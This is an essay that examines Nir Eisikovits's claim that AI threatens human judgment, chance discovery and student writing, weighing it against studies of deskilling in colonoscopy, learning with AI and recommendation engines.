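# Nir Eisikovits on AI as an existential threat to human judgment

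## The essay and the argument from Aristotle behind it

Nir Eisikovits is a professor of philosophy at the University of Massachusetts Boston and directs its Applied Ethics Center. On July 5, 2023, he published a short essay about artificial intelligence in The Conversation, an online publication where academics write for general readers. Fortune reprinted it two days later as *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, and Scientific American reprinted it on July 12 as *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*. He argues that AI threatens something essential, though not the survival of the species. He thinks that as people hand more of their decisions to software, they will gradually lose abilities they regard as part of being human.

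Eisikovits was responding to a one-sentence statement released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy organization. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's so-called godfathers. In the preceding months, executives and safety researchers had been estimating "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a large-scale catastrophe, but Eisikovits thought they were worrying about the wrong thing.

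The essay contains four claims, and they are easy to run together:

1. Fears of an AI catastrophe are "overblown and misdirected".
2. AI wears down human capacities and experiences.
3. Human life is poorer for that loss, even though the species survives it.
4. Talk of catastrophe hides the loss from view.

None of these claims entails another. Someone can believe that AI weakens people's judgment and also that it might kill them, and many readers of the essay probably do. The erosion of judgment would be no more likely if every catastrophe scenario were science fiction, as Eisikovits says they are. Near the end, he says in one sentence that talk of catastrophe hides the subtler harms. This is a claim about public attention, and he gives no evidence for it.

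His title relies on two senses of "existential". The signatories of the statement would understand an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Eisikovits means a threat to how people understand themselves and to what they value in being human, which he calls "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". The two can overlap at the extreme, since a humanity that had permanently lost its judgment would arguably have lost much of its potential as well. But Eisikovits does not claim anything so drastic. He describes gradual losses and calls the result "diminished".

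He gives three examples. People make judgment calls every day about whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, and as algorithms take these over, people will get worse at making them. People also value things they find by chance, and recommendation engines (software that chooses what to show users by predicting what they will like) replace these with predicted choices. And ChatGPT may end the writing assignments that universities use to teach critical thinking. He grows more confident as the essay goes on, without adding new evidence. He first says that AI "can" degrade abilities, a paragraph later that people "will" lose them, and by the end that algorithms are "already" undermining them.

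Two of the examples are older than ChatGPT. Eisikovits and his colleague Dan Feldman presented them in *AI is killing choice and chance* (2021), also in The Conversation, where they compared AI to satellite navigation, which usually keeps drivers from getting lost but has weakened their native sense of direction. That essay discussed predictability instead of student writing. Eisikovits and Feldman wrote that people like to think of themselves as unpredictable and that the idea of human rights partly depends on this belief, so people's rights might become less secure if software can predict their choices. The 2023 essay leaves out this argument. The 2021 essay is also more tentative about judgment, calling the rise of machine judges "a potential threat" to people's learning to exercise it.

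### The argument in steps

Only judgment has a full philosophical argument behind it, made in Eisikovits and Feldman's *AI and Phronesis* (2022), a peer-reviewed article in the journal Moral Philosophy and Politics. Phronesis, or practical judgment, is Aristotle's term for the ability to weigh the particulars of a situation and decide well, which people acquire through practice. The article predates ChatGPT, and the AI it discusses is mostly statistical machine learning. This software learns from cases people have already sorted and then sorts new ones, for example by dividing loan applicants into good and bad risks.

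Critics usually object that such software is unfair, because a model that learns from prejudiced decisions will repeat the prejudice. Eisikovits and Feldman set this problem aside because they think developers can fix it. They point out that face recognition improved after a public outcry, when companies added more images of men and women of color. So they ask what would be left to worry about if algorithms became fairer than people. In an interview for CommonWealth Beacon's *The promise and pitfalls of everyday artificial intelligence*, Eisikovits likewise said that bias is a big but answerable question, while the loss of capacity is much harder to address.

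Their answer to what would be left runs roughly like this:

1. Practical judgment consists in weighing the particulars of a situation and deciding well in light of them.
2. People acquire this capacity by exercising it, and keep it the same way.
3. Algorithms are taking over many of the decisions, above all at work, in which people used to exercise it.
4. Other occasions for judgment will not make up for the ones that disappear.
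5. So the capacity declines, possibly even in parts of life that no algorithm has entered.
6. The capacity is part of human flourishing, so people are worse off for losing it.

Eisikovits and Feldman call the possible decline outside work a spill-over effect. A manager who no longer judges job applicants might become worse at judging what a friend in trouble needs. They say only that there "may well be" such an effect, but their argument depends heavily on it. If judgment fades only in the tasks that software has taken over, the manager has lost a job skill, as typists and switchboard operators did before, and it is hard to describe that as the loss of a foundational human capacity.

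In Eisikovits and Feldman's own example of how judgment works, the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, a police officers' union, calls to collect money for the orphans of police officers, and the person who answers has to decide how much to give. She must quickly assess whether the information in the request is reliable, how much money she needs for other obligations this month, how much she has already given, and how this cause ranks among others. She has no formula for weighing these considerations, and whether a tight month outweighs a good cause depends on how tight the month is and how good the cause. If she gives the right amount to the right cause, for the right reasons and at the right time, she is generous. She is stingy if she gives nothing and lavish if she bankrupts herself. Eisikovits and Feldman describe both failures as a coarseness in handling the particulars.

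On Aristotle's account, a person becomes generous by repeatedly making decisions like this one as a generous person would, until it is second nature. If an app picks the charity and the sum for her, the money may well do more good. But she hasn't weighed the decision herself, so she will be no better at weighing the next one when another call comes.

Eisikovits and Feldman think software can step in here because this kind of learning looks a lot like machine learning. A model also weights the features of a case and gradually adjusts those weights as results come in. The two find it hard to argue that a machine is virtuous in Aristotle's sense, which requires acting knowingly, choosing the act for its own sake and doing so from a stable character. But a person can stop deciding once a model's output is good enough to use, even if the model doesn't meet those conditions.

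The charity call fits the claim about learning better than it fits the claim about lost occasions. Charitable giving is on Eisikovits and Feldman's list of decisions that are going to algorithms, but nearly everything else on the list is part of somebody's job: hiring at large chains, credit approval, tax assessment, licensing. Most people never made these decisions in the first place. Eisikovits and Feldman reply, in effect, that many people get their practice in middle-management work, which is plausible for managers but applies less to everybody else.

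### What the function argument contributes

The claim that judgment is part of human flourishing comes from Aristotle's "function argument", in the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. People do most things for the sake of something else, such as going to the dentist to keep their teeth healthy. There must be some highest good that they want for its own sake, or all desire would be futile. This good is usually called happiness (*eudaimonia*, often translated as flourishing). A thing does well when it fulfills its function. A good shoe, for example, gets its wearer comfortably from one place to another. The function of human beings is to use reason well, which in daily life means judging which desires to act on, how far and when, so a person who does this well flourishes.

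Eisikovits and Feldman admit that the argument has well-known problems. There may be no highest good. Perhaps desire really is futile, or perhaps it needs no good outside itself to be meaningful. Human beings as such may not have a function just because carpenters and eyes do. Happiness may not be a matter of function either, since the early utilitarians, and later Freud, explained it in terms of pleasure and pain or the satisfaction of desire.

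They keep a more modest set of ideas: people are creatures who make judgments, judging means weighing particulars, and judging over time is connected to having a good character. Much of the case still holds on these ideas alone. That people learn judgment by practice is a claim about habit, and it could be true even if human beings have no function.

Leaving out the function argument weakens the last step, because Eisikovits and Feldman cannot then say that a life with less judging is worse for a person regardless of what she thinks about it. They instead conclude that losing the capacity harms well-being to the extent that it is a foundational part of what people value about themselves. This makes the harm depend on a psychological fact, for which they rely on the appeal of Aristotle's picture rather than on data. Awkwardly, the harm might also shrink as the capacity eroded, because people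 who judge less might come to care less about judging. Someone who cares mostly about fair outcomes might already accept less judging in exchange for them, an objection that Eisikovits and Feldman call powerful.

### Judge Forer's resignation

To show what the loss feels like from inside, they tell the story of Lois Forer, a criminal court judge in Philadelphia. The story comes from a book by the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe, and also appears in their excerpt *The Janitor and the Judge* (2011). A 24-year-old named Michael had lost his job and could not support his wife and small daughter. One Saturday night he went out drinking, held up a taxi with a toy gun and took $50. It was his first offense. Forer sentenced him to eleven and a half months in the county jail, let him out during the day to work, and added two years of probation on condition that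 he repay the money. The prosecutor appealed, a higher court required the minimum penalty, and Forer left the bench.

Eisikovits and Feldman think she had become a judge who was not allowed to judge. They describe her work as "demoralized", meaning that it had both lost its moral content and become dispiriting. They concede that sentencing guidelines are not machine learning but consider them "close enough", because both replace human judgment with a procedure.

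Forer's own account, in *Justice by the numbers*, differs in a way that affects the comparison. Two sets of rules applied to the case. The sentencing guidelines prescribed at least 24 months, but a judge could go lower by writing an opinion that gave reasons, and Forer did so. She found this difficult because the guidelines' list of factors left out much of what moves judges, such as a defendant's small children or emotional distress. Separately, a mandatory sentencing law required at least five years for robbery on public transportation, which included taxis. Forer had held that law unconstitutional, but in 1986 the state supreme court ordered her to resentence Michael to the five years. By then he had served his original sentence, found steady work and repaid the $50. He later became a fugitive.

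The guidelines, which Eisikovits and Feldman liken to an algorithm, left Forer's judgment in place and even made her explain it. The statute took that judgment away from her, though it left some discretion to prosecutors, who could choose whether to demand the mandatory sentence. Anyone who wants to apply the story to AI has to say whether a given system resembles the guidelines or the statute, because a risk score that an official can overrule with reasons is very different from a decision that the official cannot change.

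A bigger problem with using the case as evidence of erosion is that Forer lost the authority to judge but kept the ability. The account she wrote after leaving the bench demonstrates that ability, carefully separating what mattered about Michael from what didn't. Her resignation shows that judging can matter a great deal to the person who does it, which gives the claim about value some support. To support the claim about decline, the story would have to be about other people, such as judges who came to the bench under the mandatory law, seldom had to work out a sentence themselves, and did it badly when a case required it.

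Schwartz and Sharpe give some reason to expect that such judges would do worse. They write that Forer understood Michael by comparing him with other criminals she had judged, and they describe practical wisdom as a craft that people learn by having the right experiences. A judge with no earlier cases would have no one to compare a defendant with. This is a good reason to believe that judgment needs practice, but the Forer case doesn't show how much practice it needs or how fast the ability fades without it.

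### Higher-level work and leisure

Even if practice matters that much, the argument fails if people find it elsewhere. Defenders of automation have long said that they will, usually because software will take over routine decisions and people will move up to more creative and strategic ones. Eisikovits and Feldman call this complacent. They argue that some workers will move up, but that companies buy the technology mainly to save labor, and a firm that makes the same number of products with fewer people does not need all of its former managers as strategists. They cite estimates that AI-powered automation will eliminate a third or more of existing jobs within a generation.

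That economic forecast does not cover people who keep their jobs and do them alongside software. Jinglong Yang addresses a situation closer to theirs in *Against Moral Deference* (2026), an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal. Yang argues that AI can cultivate practical judgment by doing the taxing lower-order tasks and leaving people free for higher-order reasoning, and that every disagreement between person and machine is a chance to learn. Yang adds that people have a decisive incentive to keep the final say because a machine cannot bear moral responsibility. The point about disagreement is good, but it only works if the person has formed a view before looking at the machine's. The incentive to keep the final say also doesn't quite give people a reason to think, since a busy official can sign off on every recommendation and remain fully responsible for all of them.

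Schwartz and Sharpe's other main character, a hospital custodian named Luke, provides a better argument against Eisikovits and Feldman, although nobody intended him to. Luke's job description listed carpets, mirrors and lightbulbs but did not mention people. One day he cleaned the room of a young man in a coma while the patient's father was out smoking. The father, who had been keeping watch for months, came back and angrily accused Luke of not having cleaned it. Luke started to defend himself, then decided not to and cleaned the room again where the father could see him. If a job with that description leaves room for practical judgment, then a manager who no longer picks the new hires probably still has plenty of occasions for it, including in deciding how to treat the people the software picked.

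The other familiar reply is that if machines do the work, people could use their leisure to hone their judgment in hobbies, in art or with their families. Eisikovits and Feldman answer that this requires optimism about both governments, which would have to make widespread leisure affordable, and people, who would have to use it actively. They fear that many would slide into what the philosopher John Danaher calls moral patiency, a condition in which people have things done to them and do little themselves. They also ask why anyone should prefer hypothetical future goods to skills that people have now.

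Eisikovits and Feldman have a sharper answer to the special case of apps that track a user's sleep, diet and heart rate. Such apps do create new decisions, they argue, but the decisions are all about oneself, and practical judgment develops by attending to other people. This seems right, but it also makes family life harder to dismiss, because raising a child or looking after an aging parent involves attending to others about as much as anything does, and neither depends on a world without work. Eisikovits and Feldman also contrast the optimists' hypothetical gains with present losses in skill and judgment, which they call "concrete and ongoing". But they document only that algorithms are making more of the decisions. They still have to show that people are getting worse at judging, and at this point in the argument that claim is as much a prediction as the optimists' claim that people will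 have more leisure.

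## Judgment handed to algorithms: does it weaken, and would that matter?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken a professional's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so finding more adenomas prevents more cancers. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who had grown used to AI became worse at finding adenomas without it. That would be deskilling, the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice.

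In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, this fell to 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. With the software on, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before it was introduced.

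Budzyń and colleagues assume that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. Their data allow other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients off their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned that the heavier workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, and unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones anyway. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any they missed were probably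 less dangerous.

A newer trial found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The researchers measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate showed no real change from their first.

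The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied much on the software, which did not improve their results and whose sound signal some doctors found disturbing. Nor does the trial rule out a modest loss, since the data for the experienced doctors are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. The Polish estimate was 31% lower odds, though the Norwegian trial used a different measure that ignores small polyps. It still seems plausible to me that doctors who alternate between working with and without AI slacken temporarily, but there isn't much support for a lasting loss of skill.

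### Skills that people never form

The Polish doctors had learned their craft decades before the software existed. Eisikovits and Feldman's argument also applies to people who have yet to learn theirs, and their situation may be worse. A manager who has only ever approved a program's choices lacks the experience that one who has hired hundreds of people can fall back on when the software is off.

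Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had professional software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who had AI help scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI while learning did better on a later test, and part of the gain remained after a week.

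Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems to solve online. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 people, some participants could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions, for help with eleven problems. They then lost access to the AI without warning. On the last three problems, this group got 71% right, while people who had worked without AI throughout got 77%. The whole session took about 15 minutes, which is too short to forget how to subtract fractions, so the AI group probably did worse because they had practised less and were less willing to make an effort.

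How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who said they mainly asked it for answers got 65% of the last problems right, and those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though they had scored about the same on a short test at the start.

### From polyps to practical judgment

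None of this is practical judgment in Aristotle's sense. A laboratory can check whether a growth is an adenoma, but no such test exists for a decision about a friend in trouble. Colonoscopy does sometimes call for practical judgment, for instance when a patient is in pain and the doctor has to decide whether to go on, but neither study measured that. The comparison still has some value, because a person has to notice what matters before she can weigh it, and the Polish doctors may have been noticing less. But Eisikovits and Feldman need more than a comparison to support their argument.

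There is little medical evidence on the harder kind of reasoning. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews research on doctors and AI and separates detection tasks from open-ended diagnosis, in which a doctor has to make sense of a patient's whole story. Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial tested whether the AI helped, so it can't show whether doctors reason worse after a year of using it.

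Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, get closer to the decisions Eisikovits cares about. They used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Fewer than one in 1,000 were severe cases of users handing their moral judgments to the AI, in which a user might say that she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk that the user would delegate value judgments or personal decisions, or come away with distorted beliefs, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

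Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its wording unchanged. A few regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgment that conflicted with her own values, although such a case would rarely be visible in a chat log. They also studied what happens to people during a conversation, not what they can do afterwards, so someone who lets Claude write to her partner may still be able to write the message herself.

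There is even less evidence for spill-over from work to private life. No study I know of has tested it. Liu and colleagues tested their fraction groups on more fractions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reviews research on "spillovers" of trust, in which people become less willing to use other algorithms after one has let them down. Researchers could test for spill-over of judgment by giving hiring software to some managers but not others, then comparing how well both groups handle a problem outside work a year later. Scoring their answers would be hard, which may be one reason nobody has done it. Researchers still disagree about whether using AI in some colonoscopies weakens a doctor's performance in others, and those tasks are far more alike than hiring and friendship.

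However, Eisikovits's argument may depend less on spill-over than he and Feldman thought in 2022, because chatbots have since entered private life directly. If people ask a chatbot how to answer a partner or whether a friend has treated them badly, they lose practice in the private judgments that were supposed to be safe. The results from Claude suggest that this happens, but they don't show that it is common or that anyone's judgment has declined as a result.

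### Fairer decisions for the people judged

Even if judgment does weaken, it might be worth letting it go. A loan officer who turns down a good applicant out of prejudice is exercising judgment, and may even learn from the mistake, but the applicant is still harmed. If software makes fairer decisions, the people who used to suffer from bad ones benefit, and it seems self-indulgent for officials to keep deciding because it is good for their character. Eisikovits and Feldman state this objection generously, and even allow that handing decisions to a better algorithm might be the virtuous thing to do.

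They reply that people value both good outcomes and the ability to judge, so society should at least discuss whether fairer decisions are worth the loss. They also appeal to spill-over. I don't think either reply gives the loan applicant much reason to accept a less fair decision. She has no stake in the officer's self-understanding, and calling for a discussion doesn't settle whether fairer decisions are worth the loss. Spill-over would make automation considerably more harmful, but only if it happens.

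For Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense. Losing practical judgment is much more likely to disempower people, because a person without it could hardly tell whether an algorithm's decisions served her values.

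People also need judgment to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Sánchez reports that the accuracy of people reading medical images fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Eisikovits and Feldman's argument can't draw much on this finding because they assume, for the sake of argument, that the algorithms work well. The Polish study suggests one reason that assumption is hard to check in practice. Trials usually compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it. In the months after the software arrived, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it, which looks like a gain, but the same doctors' rate had been 28.4% before. If they had slackened because of the AI, such a comparison would overstate the software's benefit.

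### Judging first and then comparing

Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, two philosophers in Taiwan, proposed a compromise in 2024. They share the worry about practical judgment but think that Eisikovits and Feldman's replies mostly restate it. People already defer to doctors and scientists, they point out, and it isn't obvious that this ruins anybody's practical wisdom. To make the problem as hard as possible, they imagine a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in virtually every kind of thinking, and stipulate that it is harmless. They then set out three principles:

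- Epistemic fulfillment: people need to exercise their reason in order to flourish, so they should exercise it as much as possible.
- Epistemic deference, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a superintelligence is more likely to be right than people are, so they should defer to its opinion whenever feasible.
- Epistemic heed: people should exercise their own reason as much as possible while paying attention to the superintelligence's opinion whenever possible.

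A person who defers to an AI lets its opinion replace her own reasons, so she would have believed the opposite if it had given the opposite answer. A person who heeds the AI works out her own view first. For example, a manager might rank the job applicants herself, then read the AI's ranking and try to understand the reasons for it. She takes any differences seriously and leans toward the AI's ranking where it is clearly more likely to be right. Tsai and Ku think of heeding as a skill that people acquire, which fits an Aristotelian view of judgment.

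They consider the objection that exercising our own judgment is a waste of effort if the AI is right anyway. They answer that people still walk, although there are faster ways to get around, because walking is good for them. But a walker's choice delays only the walker, so the comparison works less well when a patient is waiting for a diagnosis.

A perfect adviser causes a further problem. Whenever the manager and the AI disagree, she knows she is wrong. Ranking the applicants herself first may keep her ability in shape, but it is only practice, and Judge Forer left the bench because she wanted her judgment to decide something. With an imperfect adviser, the manager may be right when they disagree, but keeping the last word can lead to worse decisions. In the trial of open-ended diagnosis, the doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 did alone. They weren't deferring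 to it, and they would have done better on those cases if they had.

### Responsibility as a reason to stay engaged

Yang, who builds on Tsai and Ku, bases the incentive to keep the final say on an argument about artificial moral agents. These are future systems that would choose their own ethical standards and act on them without human supervision. For Aristotle, a person is responsible for an act if she does it voluntarily and knows what she is doing. Yang thinks a machine could meet the first condition but not the second, because knowing what matters morally requires feelings such as pity and shame, and a machine without consciousness has none. Punishing it would be like kicking a rock that had rolled downhill and hurt someone. So humans remain responsible for what the machine does.

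Yang calculates that if a system gets 95% of its ethical judgments right, its chance of getting every judgment right in a situation is about 77% when the situation calls for five in a row and below 60% when it calls for ten. The arithmetic is correct (0.95⁵ is about 0.774 and 0.95¹⁰ about 0.599), but it assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real errors often cluster, because one misread fact can spoil several steps. If errors always occurred together, the system would get all ten steps right 95% of the time, and if no situation ever contained more than one error, the figure would be 50%. Yang also treats one mistake as ruining the whole, though a later step can sometimes correct an earlier one.

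Yang concludes from this that a machine would need to be about 99.99% accurate before people could trust it to decide alone. That figure doesn't follow from the calculation, which doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. At 99.9% accuracy per step, all ten steps would be right 99% of the time. More seriously, the same arithmetic applies to people. An official who is right 95% of the time also has a less than 60% chance of getting through ten independent steps without a mistake. To justify human authority on grounds of accuracy, Yang would have to show that people do better or that they reliably catch the machine's errors.

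Colonoscopy is a reasonable test of whether an incentive to stay engaged is enough, because the software only gave advice, the doctors remained responsible for their patients, and on days without AI they had to rely on their own judgment. If the software caused the Polish decline, responsibility was not enough to keep them attentive. If the workload caused it, the decline doesn't count against Yang's argument, and the Norwegian results fit that argument fairly well. But the Norwegian results don't support Yang's stronger claim that working with AI builds judgment. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the doctors' improvement to last without the software, and in the adjusted analysis it did not. The conversations with Claude also cast some doubt on Yang's argument, since people have strong reasons to stay engaged in their own love lives and some of them still let the AI write their messages.

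In both colonoscopy studies, the software marks the screen while the doctor is still looking, so she has no chance to judge first and neither study tests Tsai and Ku's procedure. A clinic could require doctors to look once without the AI and then again with it on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people think before they accept a suggestion. The people who asked for hints with their fractions did better, which gives some reason to expect that this would help. But thinking first takes longer, and a firm that buys hiring software to save labor would lose most of the saving if its managers had to rank every applicant before seeing the software's ranking.

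## Chance discoveries and student writing

Eisikovits needs a different argument about chance than about judgment, because someone who lets Netflix pick tonight's movie doesn't lose much of a skill. He writes that people value serendipity, which he describes as coming across a place, person or activity by accident, being drawn into it and later appreciating the part that accident played. He says the role of recommendation engines is to reduce serendipity and replace it "with planning and prediction".

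In their 2021 essay for The Conversation, Eisikovits and Feldman gave two reasons to worry about recommendation engines. The engines use people's past likes to choose what they will probably like next, so people's options might be "constrained by their pasts" in a new way. They also thought that people, who like being unpredictable, would lose something significant if software could usually guess what they would do next. In *AI and the Grounds for Human Rights* (2022), Eisikovits links this second worry to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that people need room for spontaneity to flourish. Eisikovits reads Mill as saying that people have to feel unpredictable, whether or not they are, to feel committed to their lives. He grants that the recommendations will mostly be pleasant.

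### How an engine fills a screen

A streaming service records what each subscriber plays, how long she watches and what she gives a thumbs-up. It uses these records to estimate how likely she is to play each title, and puts the most likely ones where she will look first. Aridor, Chou and colleagues explain in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) that Netflix does this in stages. One program ranks the titles within each row of the home page, and another chooses and orders the rows.

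Ranking by likelihood can hide a large part of someone's taste. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) imagines a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action movies, and an engine with ten slots to fill. If the engine has data only on which genres she likes, it is most accurate when it fills all ten slots with romances, which will match her choice of genre 70% of the time. Picking genres at random in her own proportions would match it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

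Real engines also know about individual movies, but that may not help. The chance that she plays a particular movie is the chance that she wants its genre, multiplied by the chance that she picks that movie within the genre. Steck, who worked at Netflix, estimated from a public data set that the top title in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth. Suppose, then, that the top title in each genre gets 2.1% of the genre's plays and the tenth gets 1%:

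- Best action movie: 0.3 × 2.1% = 0.63%
- Tenth-best romance: 0.7 × 1% = 0.70%

The tenth romance still scores higher than the best action movie, so romances fill all ten slots. With a history of 65 romances and 35 action movies, the best action movie would score about 0.74%, compared with 0.65% for the tenth romance, and would get a slot. A small difference in someone's history can therefore determine whether a third of her taste appears on the screen.

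Steck's remedy is to re-rank the list. A program builds it one title at a time, rewarding predicted appeal and subtracting a penalty when the mix of genres departs from the viewer's own. With a large enough penalty, she gets roughly seven romances and three action movies, though accuracy falls somewhat. That list still reproduces her past tastes, which is Eisikovits and Feldman's worry. Steck also suggests giving some weight to every genre, so that the list can include ones she has never tried.

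### What people end up watching

Netflix has tested whether improving its recommendation engine narrows what people watch. For 60 days in early 2025, in an experiment covering 8.56 million people, it kept some subscribers on a frozen version of the engine while others got every update. Aridor and colleagues, all of them Netflix employees at the time, report that subscribers with the updated engine played 1.2% more distinct titles, and that an index of how concentrated viewing was on a few titles fell by 1.2%. Viewing shifted away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half gained almost nothing. Subscribers also relied slightly more on recommendations, so in this case better prediction went together with more variety.

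But a count of distinct titles can be high even when every title is a romance. An older experiment at Spotify shows how listeners can differ more from one another while each hears a narrower range. In 2019, the company offered podcasts to 852,937 subscribers who had never played one there. Some saw ten podcasts chosen to fit their taste in music, and others saw the ten most popular among people of their age, gender and country. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) found that personalization increased listening by 28.9% and made listeners differ more from one another. Among those who played at least one podcast, though, the variety of categories per person was 11.5% lower in the personalized group. They warn against reading this last figure as cause and effect, because personalization also brought in people who would otherwise have played nothing.

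Both experiments compare one way of recommending with another, and neither shows what people would find without recommendations. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) come a little closer in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, using a statistical model of two million American Netflix users. They estimate that recommending the same popular titles to everyone would raise the concentration index by 42.5%, while recommending titles at random would lower it by only 2.5% and reduce viewing by 16%. Before streaming, people found things through bestseller lists and a few television channels, which worked more like the popular list than like random picks. Compared with those, a recommendation engine probably introduces people to many things they would not otherwise have found.

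A recommendation engine can also miss things its users would have loved. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a short-video platform that tried to get its users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and people kept using the platform more for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think that some users had always liked celebrity videos, but the engine had shown them too few to learn this. The campaign accidentally supplied the missing data, and the engine then recommended more celebrity videos.

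This supports the worry that people's pasts can confine them, since an engine that shows people only what they are predicted to like is unlikely to reveal what else they might like. It also suggests that companies could profit from a little randomness. Eisikovits conceded in 2022 that randomly generated discoveries might one day replace natural ones.

### Whether a recommended find can be an accident

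Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) interviewed 17 people in Belgium for *What Is Serendipity?* about discoveries they had made through recommendations. A woman who usually watched fantasy series on Netflix came across a documentary about twins and became a vegetarian. A man found a new wave band from Belarus through Spotify, got into the genre with his friends, and now goes with them to a festival in The Hague every year. Another man said LinkedIn showed him relevant articles about his field, but that he expected them and wouldn't have missed them. Binst and colleagues count the first two as serendipity and the third as merely useful.

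The interviewers asked for examples of valuable discoveries, so the study shows that recommendation engines can produce them but not how often they do. Many interviewees struggled to remember any recommendation that had improved their lives.

Eisikovits could reply that the documentary was no accident, since Netflix's software put it on her screen. But she wasn't looking for it, and ordinary luck often involves somebody else's plan. If a host seats two strangers together because she thinks they will get along, they may well call their meeting a lucky accident. They might not if the host had known with near certainty how the evening would go. Netflix is far from that certainty, at least for the woman in Belgium, who said that some of the unusual things at the top of her screen were really bad. So the reply is fairly weak today but would get stronger as recommendation engines improved, which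 is roughly what Eisikovits and Feldman expected in 2021.

Their point about unpredictability is harder to support. They offer no evidence that people mind when someone predicts them correctly, and people often enjoy it when a friend does. One of the Belgian interviewees was feeling low when Facebook showed him a well-timed quote, and he was grateful to it "for understanding me". Another liked a few posts during a sad period, and within a day or two his recommendations had filled up with depressing ones. He quit the platform, upset that the engine kept treating him as the person he had been a few days earlier. Two anecdotes are limited evidence, but they suggest that being held to one's past is the more serious of the two complaints.

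All of this evidence concerns things to watch, hear or buy. Eisikovits also had people and places in mind, and a streaming experiment can't show whether software makes someone less likely to walk into a café by mistake and meet a friend there.

### Writing assignments after ChatGPT

In 2023, Eisikovits wrote that ChatGPT was "in the process of eliminating" the role of writing assignments at universities. If that happened, he added, teachers would lose a key tool for getting students to think critically. He gave no argument for either the forecast about universities or the claim about how people learn.

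The forecast was too strong. Universities still assign writing, though many teachers now want to watch students do it. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of blue books, the booklets in which American students write exams by hand, had risen 80% in two years at the student store of the University of California, Berkeley. The University of Sydney separates supervised assessments from open ones in which students may use AI. Some teachers have turned to oral exams. Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, had an AI voice agent examine 36 students for about $15 in total.

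These measures protect grades better than they protect teaching. A supervised exam can show whether a student can construct an argument, but it doesn't give her a week to realize the argument is wrong and start again. An oral exam checks whether she understood what she handed in. If writing teaches critical thinking mainly through drafting and revising, the take-home essay is the assignment most worth saving, but it is also the easiest to give to a chatbot.

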